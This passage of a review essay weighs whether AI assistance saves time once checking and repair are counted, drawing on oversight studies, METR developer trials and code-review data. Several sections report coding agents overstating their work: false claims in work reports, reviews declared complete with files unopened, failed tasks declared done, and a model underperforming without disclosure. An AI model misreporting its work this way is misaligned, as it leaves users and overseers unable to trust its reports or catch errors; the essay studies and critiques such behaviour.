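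Some checking also happens after the work is officially finished. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and more fixes followed later that month. A measure that stopped at the release would not have counted this work.

AI can also save time for people who never use it. OpenAI's September report describes teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on improving its systems. Requests in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked them up. An estimate based only on the researchers' own time would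 leave out the time those support teams saved.

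## The view that checking is the user's job and the danger is that it gets skipped

People who hold this view think users should check AI output, because someone has to be responsible for a legal brief or a software release, and that person needs to know whether it is right. They worry about users who believe they have checked the output when they have not, because any errors then go out with the user's approval.

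### Why checking belongs to the user

On this view, reviewing an AI draft is part of an analyst's job, just as reviewing a junior colleague's report is part of a manager's. The careful analyst in Lijo's thought experiment spent 28 minutes on checks and corrections, and nobody should expect to save that time, because it was part of the job.

Users also know things about a task that they never put in the prompt. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to use Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. One task was to find how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family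 lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Some participants changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw a result. Someone would still have to decide such things if the model were more accurate, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain important as models improve.

The law sometimes requires a person to be involved as well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but they doubt that the people given this role can perform it.

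### How the approver's job wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to get a task done while also judging whether each action the agent proposes is safe and correct. Agents ask for permission repeatedly, and after enough harmless requests people stop paying attention to what they are approving. The paper calls this approval fatigue.

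To judge a single request properly, the user has to keep in mind the goal, the agent's plan, what it has already done and the current state of the files or accounts it is working on. Meanwhile the agent produces reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. People under this kind of mental load tend to fall back on quick judgements, such as trusting a fluent explanation, and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task.

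Over time, people who stop doing a task lose the skill they need to judge it, as Bainbridge observed of plant operators, and newcomers may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on users' approvals, so if tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize. The difference is real, but much of their evidence about lasting harm comes from older kinds of automation and from users' own accounts. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Experiments lasting an hour or so can show that people check badly, but they can't show that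 months of using agents made people worse at checking.

### Checks that miss the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed of these experiments. It uses "oversight" broadly, to include checking finished work, and distinguishes three kinds that people often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully users think they have evaluated the agent's work. Behavioral oversight is what they can be seen doing, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the error.

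Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it failed the tests supplied with the task, so the error was obvious. In the other two it had a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants had to run these tests before handing in their work, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

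In one task, the agent wrote code to total a member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study recorded an outcome. The table follows the main route to a fix.

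| How far the participant got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The paper's conclusion that participants "never produced the one piece of evidence" they needed is too strong, since they produced it in almost half of the tasks.

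These counts also suggest that skipping the check is only a small part of the problem. Of the 43 failures, six involved no check beyond the required tests. In 23, the extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five, participants tested for a different plausible error. In another five, they misread evidence that revealed the defect, and in the last four they recognized the defect but could not fix it.

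Participants' confidence did little to predict these failures. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time was a better predictor. Tasks took 10.8 minutes when participants fixed a defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though part of that gap is the time spent on the repair. Participants who fixed a defect also spent a larger share of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

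After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized more of the defects. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24, but when a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 defects came from only six people, so the true difference could easily be smaller.

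The study cannot show how often people miss errors at work, because Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. One participant also said the tasks felt low-stakes and that more serious work would get more checking. The findings on confidence matter more for this view, because they suggest that asking users whether they checked, or how sure they are, is a poor way to tell whether the check worked.

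### What the assistant's own account leaves out

Users who cannot repeat the whole task rely on the agent's account of it, which may be a trace (a step-by-step record of actions and reasoning) or a short report at the end.

A trace can contain evidence of an error and still not help, because the trace is too long. In the aquarium task, ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of them went on to find the right answer. In a pizza order, the agent's log recorded three items added to the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

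Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried shorter displays on 12 people, most of whom had taken part in the first study. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took longer with the list. The displays came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can carry out a step badly even when its plan is sensible.

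For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the matching parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this new display and four with the ordinary one. When they correctly spotted an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. But they were hardly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 with the ordinary one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one.

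With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no time saving. The false confidence plausibly came from the display. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met got a green tick.

Final reports can mislead in a similar way. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also studied 339 claims that agents had corrected after users challenged them, and 69% of these had overstated what the work achieved.

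Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user had asked it to update was unchanged. Another agent reported that a fix was live and "healthy", but the health check was for the previous version. A user who sees passing tests has a good reason to stop checking, which makes such errors harder to catch than a claim with no work behind it. Once users objected, sorting out the problem took another 4.3 turns of conversation on average.

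The problem appears far smaller in a much larger study, *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026). The description clearly failed to match the code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests written by agents, though the rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% between agents. When the researchers classified mismatches by hand, the most common kind was a description of changes the agent had not made.

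The two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues counted a report if it contained even one wrong claim, such as a minor miscount. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score based on a description's length, the file types it mentioned and the kind of task. This score can catch a description that mentions new tests when no test file changed, but not a false claim that a fix works. It also missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

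*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026), another study of pull requests, found that agents' descriptions of their edits were generally consistent with the code. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual edits well but were worse than people at summarizing a whole pull request. The evidence suggests that users can usually trust an agent's description of what it changed, but should be warier of a claim that the change is complete or solves the problem.

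*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) directly tested models' claims of completeness. The researchers asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

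In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed the review was complete, and in another 28% it did not disclose the gap. Reviews falsely described as complete missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for reviews in which the agent opened every file. Reviews with a disclosed gap missed 77%, but their readers would at least know that someone still had to check the unopened files.

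Smyth and colleagues made their five scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to all agent work. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. But among the Claude and GPT models in the study, the more capable ones were no more likely to disclose an incomplete review.

Agents can also report success after a task has failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) disrupted web tasks, for example by faking a message that a shop had accepted a return. Four of the six text-based agents declared the task complete in at least 99% of these runs, and between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done some work less well without disclosing it.

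Software can do some of the checking of these reports. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to compare each claim with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when the researchers simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. A user with such a tool would have fewer claims to investigate, but might also be more likely to trust the false claims it missed.

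### When to ask the user to check

Most agents work through a long task and let the user inspect the result at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight people who tried this with existing agents were dissatisfied. When the result looked wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Checking every step would avoid the long search, but one participant said they would then rather do the task themselves.

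Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to find the best compromise. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, and one wrong step spoils all the steps after it. If the user checks only after *n* steps, the expected number of steps to redo is

*n* − (*p* + *p*² + … + *pⁿ*)

In the shopping task from the study, the agent took eight steps of about 20 seconds each, and each step had an 87.5% chance of success. With one check at the end, the agent has to redo 3.4 steps on average, which takes 68 seconds. With another check halfway, the average falls to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds, so the extra check is worthwhile if it takes the user less than 24 seconds. This simplified calculation assumes that redone steps succeed and leaves out the time spent finding the error. Zhou and colleagues include that time, which makes early checks more valuable.

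They tested their model on 48 people using a simulated agent with planted errors. Checks placed according to the model cut the average task time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Participants saved about 29% of their time when the error came early, but lost 4.5% when it came late.

Once a user approves a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, which assumes that users catch errors when they check. Yet the eight participants in the preliminary study missed an error in five of 40 trials. If users miss errors as often as they did in *Looks Fine to Me*, they could approve a mistake at an intermediate check, which would direct attention away from it. Better timing can make checking quicker, but users still need to know what to look for.

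### Moving the blame along with the work

People who think AI mostly moves work can cite the same evidence in reply. If users often cannot find the errors, making them responsible for checking moves the blame onto them as well as the work. Mitchell and colleagues write that responsibility for oversight now falls almost entirely on users, while the mechanisms they need for it are "virtually absent". An employer who requires a signature but allows no time for a proper check gets someone to blame without making the work safer.

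The users least able to check an assistant's work may not know it. Beginners in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 17% of the silent defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers, but were not correspondingly less confident. One participant understood what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. Coding agents let people produce programs they could not have written and cannot fully evaluate. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that such users may keep formal responsibility without the understanding to exercise it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly warn that long lists of an agent's actions create "an illusion of accountability".

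Users may be least likely to catch serious failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts about agents to list 23 ways in which agents fail the people who delegate work to them. They then asked 73 experienced users about these failures, and the ones users rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. The ratings are opinions, not a test of what people notice, but people who had experienced a failure did rate it as easier to notice than those who had not.

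The reply leaves room for holding people responsible for AI-assisted work, but it shows that doing so is reasonable only if they have the knowledge and time to check it. An advanced programmer reviewing a short function usually has both. A beginner approving code they can't read lacks the knowledge, and a clinician signing an AI-drafted note between appointments may lack the time.

Mitchell and colleagues propose ways for developers and employers to take on some of the responsibility. A reviewer could record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and someone who gains nothing from approving the output could do the review. Employers could drop targets that reward volume, and have staff regularly do the task without AI to keep up their skills. They could also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants improved after seeing their results, which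 gives some reason to think this sort of feedback would help.

These measures have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge performance. Users may dislike tools that slow them down. Reviews and practice without AI also take staff time, which an employer would have to subtract from the time AI saves.

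## Whether programmers save time once checking and repair are counted

The first two views disagree about net time saved, which researchers can measure. Programming has some of the best measurements, because software projects keep lists of separate tasks and it is clear when each one is finished. Much of the evidence comes from two METR experiments. Programmers lost time with AI in the first, run in early 2025, and probably saved time in the second, which began that August.

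### METR's early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

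The developers reported all the time they spent on each issue, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. The total covers their own specifying, checking and repair, but not the reviewer's time. They also had to define the issues before the coin toss, so splitting the same work into more pieces when using AI could not make them look more productive. Earlier field experiments found increases of 14% to 51% in measures such as lines of code and pull requests, but those increases could reflect such splitting.

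The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. They took 19% longer per issue when they could use AI. The confidence interval, a range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. METR estimated that three quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

This result comes from early-2025 tools and developers who knew their projects very well. Developers seemed to lose more time on the kinds of issue they had most experience with. One developer who was using an unfamiliar programming feature thought AI had saved three hours. Others said the models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code had to stay because of older data. In METR's preliminary tests, agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of an issue right by themselves, but they typically left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's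 style rules. A developer would have had to fix these problems before the project accepted the change.

### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, and analysed 84 hours from 74 issues. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing AI output and idling. One developer said he went on Twitter while the AI worked.

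Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time, which is too little to explain the slowdown. Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Review and cleanup would account for about 11 of the 19 extra minutes, and waiting, at 4% of the time, for about five more, which leaves a few minutes unexplained. If AI also saved some coding and searching time, as their smaller share of the total suggests, the unexplained time is greater.

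Failed attempts probably account for much of the rest. Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor's AI generated. At that rate, by the formula given earlier for repeated attempts, someone who kept prompting until they could accept the result would need about 2.3 rounds on average. But developers sometimes gave up and wrote the code themselves, wasting the time they had spent prompting, waiting and testing. One reported losing at least an hour this way. The 9% may also leave out some checking, because running the AI's code to see whether it worked could have counted as testing.

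All the developers said they had to modify the AI-generated code they accepted, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. The trial therefore supports the view that AI moves work onto users, who spent time getting output worth reading as well as reading it.

Mozannar and colleagues had earlier recorded programmers' activity in more detail for *Reading Between the Lines* (2022). Twenty-one people at a large organization each spent about 12 minutes on a programming task with the August 2022 version of Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Each then watched a recording of their session and labelled what they had been doing at each moment.

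Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the session, more than any other activity, while writing new code took 14%. Activities that existed only because of Copilot, such as checking, prompting, waiting and editing suggestions, took 51.5% of the time in total. Nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so these figures show how the work changed but not whether it took longer. The share spent on checking is hard to compare with METR's 9% because Copilot showed these programmers a new suggestion about every 15 seconds.

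In the same study, programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion intending to check it later, so timing that stopped at acceptance missed some of the checking. Measured that way, checking took an average of 3.25 seconds. Including the later checking raised the average to 15.21 seconds. Programmers went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first.

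More recent complaints are also more about bad output than the effort of reading it. In the JetBrains survey, Agarwal and colleagues asked technical staff what had made them lose time when they used coding agents. Of the 67 who gave a substantive answer, 49% described wrong or poor output, 24% blamed problems such as setup, outages and usage limits, 21% mentioned prompting and steering, and 18% mentioned verification.

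### Why developers felt faster

Before starting, the developers in METR's study forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. On average, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

Based on the average estimate, a developer who spent 119 minutes on an issue with AI would have believed that AI saved about 30 minutes. According to the trial, the issue would have taken 100 minutes without AI, so using it added 19 minutes.

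AI may make work feel quicker by making it easier, which is a benefit even if it saves no time. Some of METR's developers said working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. In the JetBrains survey, 51% of technical staff who used agents said agents had lowered their mental load, while 31% said agents had raised it.

After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though most of them had lost time with it without realizing it. This weakens the argument that people would abandon a tool that slowed them down. The developers may still have had good reasons to keep it, such as preferring easier work or expecting to get faster with practice.

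The developers were better at judging which issues suited AI than at judging whether it saved time overall. AI did not slow them down on issues where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. The lower the forecast saving, the more time they lost.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a review of 45 studies of coding assistants, also found positive effects more often in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements or statistically tested results. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and those that measured time did so in such different ways that the review could usually compare only whether it went up or down. The review therefore doesn't show how much people overestimate the savings, but it gives a reason to put more weight on timed experiments than on surveys.

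### How firm the 19% figure is

Lijo reanalysed METR's data and reproduced the 19% figure, which is the typical proportional change on an issue. Lijo also found that another kind of average, which compares the total hours developers would spend with and without AI, gives 24%.

A made-up example shows how the typical proportional change can differ from the change in total time. Two issues would each take an hour without AI. With AI, one takes half an hour and the other takes two hours. One time halves and the other doubles, so the typical proportional change is zero, but the total rises from two hours to two and a half, or 25%. In METR's data, times varied more when developers could use AI, which raises the total in the same way. An employer paying by the hour would care more about the 24% increase in total time.

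Both figures are adjusted because the issues assigned to AI happened to be somewhat longer. Without that adjustment, total hours were 34% higher with AI.

Lijo also recalculated the confidence interval for the 19% increase in time, using a method suited to small numbers of developers. The new interval runs from 0.2% less time to 41.6% more, so it barely includes zero. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large saving in this setting, but weaker evidence that AI slowed developers down.

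Even if AI slowed the work on average, it may not have slowed most of the issues. Each issue was done only once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that the data are consistent with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%.

The trial's closest measure of missed defects is the time developers spent making changes after review, which averaged 14.9 minutes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, it would account for a little under a quarter of the slowdown on a two-hour issue. Becker and colleagues judged the pull requests to be of similar quality, and every developer said they submitted only high-quality work. The trial therefore gives little sign that these developers passed extra errors on to reviewers, and they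 seem to have fixed most of them before review.

### The late-2025 follow-up

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Negative figures in the table mean tasks took less time with AI.

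| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later estimates show a saving, but neither rules out a small loss. The new developers appeared to save less time than the returning ones, although the intervals overlap too much to show a real difference. They might have been expected to save more, since some worked on the kind of smaller, newer project where METR had thought AI could help most. As in the first trial, the result depends on which average is used. Lijo compares total hours and gets a saving of 25% instead of 18% for the returning developers, but draws no conclusion from so few people.

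METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers now refused to do half their work without AI, so the experiment missed some of the people who expected the most from AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more of these developers.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on the two thirds of their tasks that developers submit, but would save 50% on the third they hold back. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the true saving is 20%, but the experiment would measure 5%.

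Some developers also didn't finish tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster than it is.

Agents also made task times harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. Amy Deng of METR has argued that assigning developers one issue at a time may understate what they gain from running several agents at once. Some developers said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they used AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. Comparing only times ignores these differences, whether the work done with AI was better or worse.

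The argument that the true savings were larger depends on developers knowing which tasks suit AI. In the first trial, developers badly misjudged the overall saving, but their ranking of tasks was informative. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found the same pattern in the second trial. AI saved about 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. AI would therefore probably have saved more on the tasks they held back than on the ones they submitted.

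Any estimate of how much bigger the saving is would be a guess. TFD found a saving of 6% across all the data, and a rough correction raised it to 20%. The correction assumes that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones with the largest savings in the data. These assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour a large saving, and TFD presents the 20% as an illustration. The savings on the missing tasks could also have been larger than any in the data.

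METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. That seems right, since the second experiment is hard to reconcile with AI still slowing experienced developers down by a fifth, but does not establish that AI saves them half their time.

### What is known about 2026 agents

No randomized trial appears to have timed professional developers using 2026 agents on their ordinary work. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) says that all the productivity studies it reviews tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not agents. This slightly overstates the gap, because developers in METR's first group used Cursor's agent on 55% of the issues where they were allowed to use AI. However, agents have improved a great deal since then.

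The other evidence from 2026 suggests larger savings but lacks a comparison group. METR's survey respondents estimated their own gains, and Epoch AI says its study of code written for Codex does not provide causal evidence.

Surveys suggest that developers' work has shifted from writing code toward reviewing it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice. Both times, 69% felt they spent less time overall on six development tasks. By the second survey, 82% reported spending less time writing code. Reviewing was the only task on which developers did not, on average, report spending less time. One participant had become less cautious over six months about checking code, while another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

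Some of the apparent savings may come from checking less, since a developer who stops reading every line will finish sooner whether or not the model has improved enough to justify it. In METR's first trial, 75% of developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted AI code that later proved to have a subtle bug. The two groups are not directly comparable, because METR's developers worked on projects with unusually strict standards.

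Using an agent can also make later work harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game based on tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked.

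Both groups then had to add features to their games without the agent. The students who had used it did slightly better, but only because they started with better code. They did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version. Both tools used GPT-4.1, an older model. Everyone had some AI help, so the study did not compare the agent with unaided work. Professionals could also use an agent for the later changes. The disadvantage would matter most when an agent fails or when someone has to explain the code, and a trial that stops when the first version is finished would not measure it.

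### The study that would settle the question

METR is considering several ways to fix its experiment, each with drawbacks. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the ones that suit AI, but the tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce this problem, but fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

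A better study could combine these ideas by having a team lead choose real tasks from the team's backlog before anyone knew which ones would involve AI. Each developer would then spend several days working with agents and several days without, in random order. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) used a similar design on a small scale. On the first day, one group worked without AI in the morning and with an agent in the afternoon, while the other group did the reverse. The team lead set the task time limits. The study had too few developers to support general conclusions.

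Developers in the larger study could run as many agents as they liked. The researchers would measure the total human hours, including reviewers' hours, needed to finish a whole set of tasks, so nobody would have to decide which task each minute belonged to. Auditors who didn't know how each piece of code had been written would check all of it for defects, as Lijo recommends. A few months later, other developers would modify the code, and the researchers would compare how long that took.

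The study would have to be large. Lijo estimates that METR's first trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues. With the same number of issues per developer as in that trial, the study would need about 88 developers. At two hours per issue and METR's original pay of $150 an hour, their time would cost about $400,000, before paying reviewers and auditors.

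If total hours fell and the auditors found no more defects than in the unaided work, AI would have saved time even with checking counted. If reviewers lost as much time as developers saved, AI would only have moved work from developers to reviewers. Fewer hours but more defects would suggest that developers had skipped checks the code still needed, and the later modifications would help show how much repair those defects needed.

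## Whether the cost passes to code reviewers and maintainers

The programming trials timed the people who wrote the code, but someone else usually reviews a pull request before it is merged. The reviewer is often a teammate in a company, or in an open-source project, a maintainer who may be a volunteer.

### How an author's saving becomes a reviewer's loss

Suppose a contributor takes three hours to write a change by hand and a maintainer takes half an hour to review it. With AI, the contributor writes three changes in the same three hours, and the maintainer needs an hour and a half to review them. If all three are worth having, the project gets three changes for four and a half hours of work instead of one for three and a half. If only one is worth having, the project gets the same result as before, but the maintainer works an extra hour.

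The amount of work reviewers take on therefore depends partly on how many changes they reject. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, collected 9,428 closed pull requests that agents had written for popular Python projects. The projects merged 90% of those from OpenAI's Codex but only 38% of those from Cognition's Devin. If every review took half an hour, maintainers would spend 33 minutes per merged Codex change and 79 per merged Devin change. In practice, they can close some pull requests after a glance.

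Each review may also take longer, because someone who submits an agent's code may be unable to explain it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed developers' blog posts and Reddit threads. One writer described reviewing AI code as "reconstructing intent".

Reviewers report the same pressure in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026). In the survey, 78% said more pull requests needed review after AI-authored ones became common in their projects. One objected to AI use that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". The survey collected opinions and recollections, so it shows that reviewers feel the burden but doesn't measure how many hours it takes.

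### Experienced contributors after Copilot's launch

GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot in June 2021 that officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a natural experiment. It compares Microsoft's open-source projects in those five languages with Microsoft's projects in seven others, such as Java and C++, from a year before the launch to a year after. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, so the results describe everyone who worked in a supported language.

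Projects in supported languages gained 4.3% more pull requests and 17.7% more lines of code relative to the other projects. Authors also made 2.4% more follow-up commits (saved sets of changes) for the same number of pull requests, which suggests their first versions needed more correction.

The study defines core contributors as the quarter who made the most commits before Copilot's launch. After the launch, this group reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits, while the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute more, and that experts gave up some of their own programming to review the results.

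The paper also states that core contributors' commits fell by 42.9% compared with other contributors'. This figure is a slip. The statistical model estimates changes in the logarithm of commits, and its coefficient for this difference is −0.357. Converting it to a percentage gives

*e*^(−0.357) − 1 ≈ −0.30

or a fall of 30%. The 42.9% comes from dropping the minus sign. Other contributors' commits rose by about 15%, a coefficient of 0.142. Adding the two coefficients gives a net fall of 19% for core contributors, so the headline figure is consistent with the model.

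Reviewing alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size. By the paper's estimate, each core contributor reviewed about 10 more pull requests a year and made 164 fewer commits. Before the launch, they had averaged about six commits for every pull request they wrote. For reviewing to explain the whole fall, each extra review would have had to take as long as writing nearly three pull requests.

Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. People selected for being unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, and inactive people tend to become more active. The comparison languages could correct for this, but the paper's equations have no separate term for how core contributors in those languages changed. Regression to the mean would not explain why core contributors did more reviewing, but the evidence that their reviewing rose more than other people's is only borderline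 significant.

The study is reasonable evidence that a small amount of review work shifted toward experienced people, and weaker evidence that this shift reduced their output by a fifth. It also looked at an early version of Copilot, whereas today's agents can write and submit a whole pull request.

### Who fixes the faults that get through

Some of the cost appears only after a project has accepted a change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from people, nearly all from the first seven months of 2025, and looked for later pull requests that repaired a fault the original had introduced. A repair counted only if the project merged it within 30 days and it changed at least one of the same files. The researchers labelled a sample by hand and used an AI model for the rest. In a check, 90% of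 the repairs the model identified were genuine.

During the period covered for both groups, 3.68% of agents' changes needed a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). But the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes, while people opened 27.4%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to changes written by people.

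Agents' changes needed more fixes than human changes, but people wrote fewer of those fixes. Multiplying the rates gives roughly 10 fixes by people for every 1,000 agent changes, and 21 for every 1,000 human changes. However, people may also have worked on the fixes that agents opened, by finding the fault, describing it to the agent and reviewing the new code. The study did not measure that time.

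The extra work is probably still small. Agents' changes needed about 13 more fixes per 1,000 than people's. Even if each fix took an hour, this would add less than a minute of work per merged change. The true figure could be higher, because the study missed slower repairs, repairs made in other files and faults nobody noticed.

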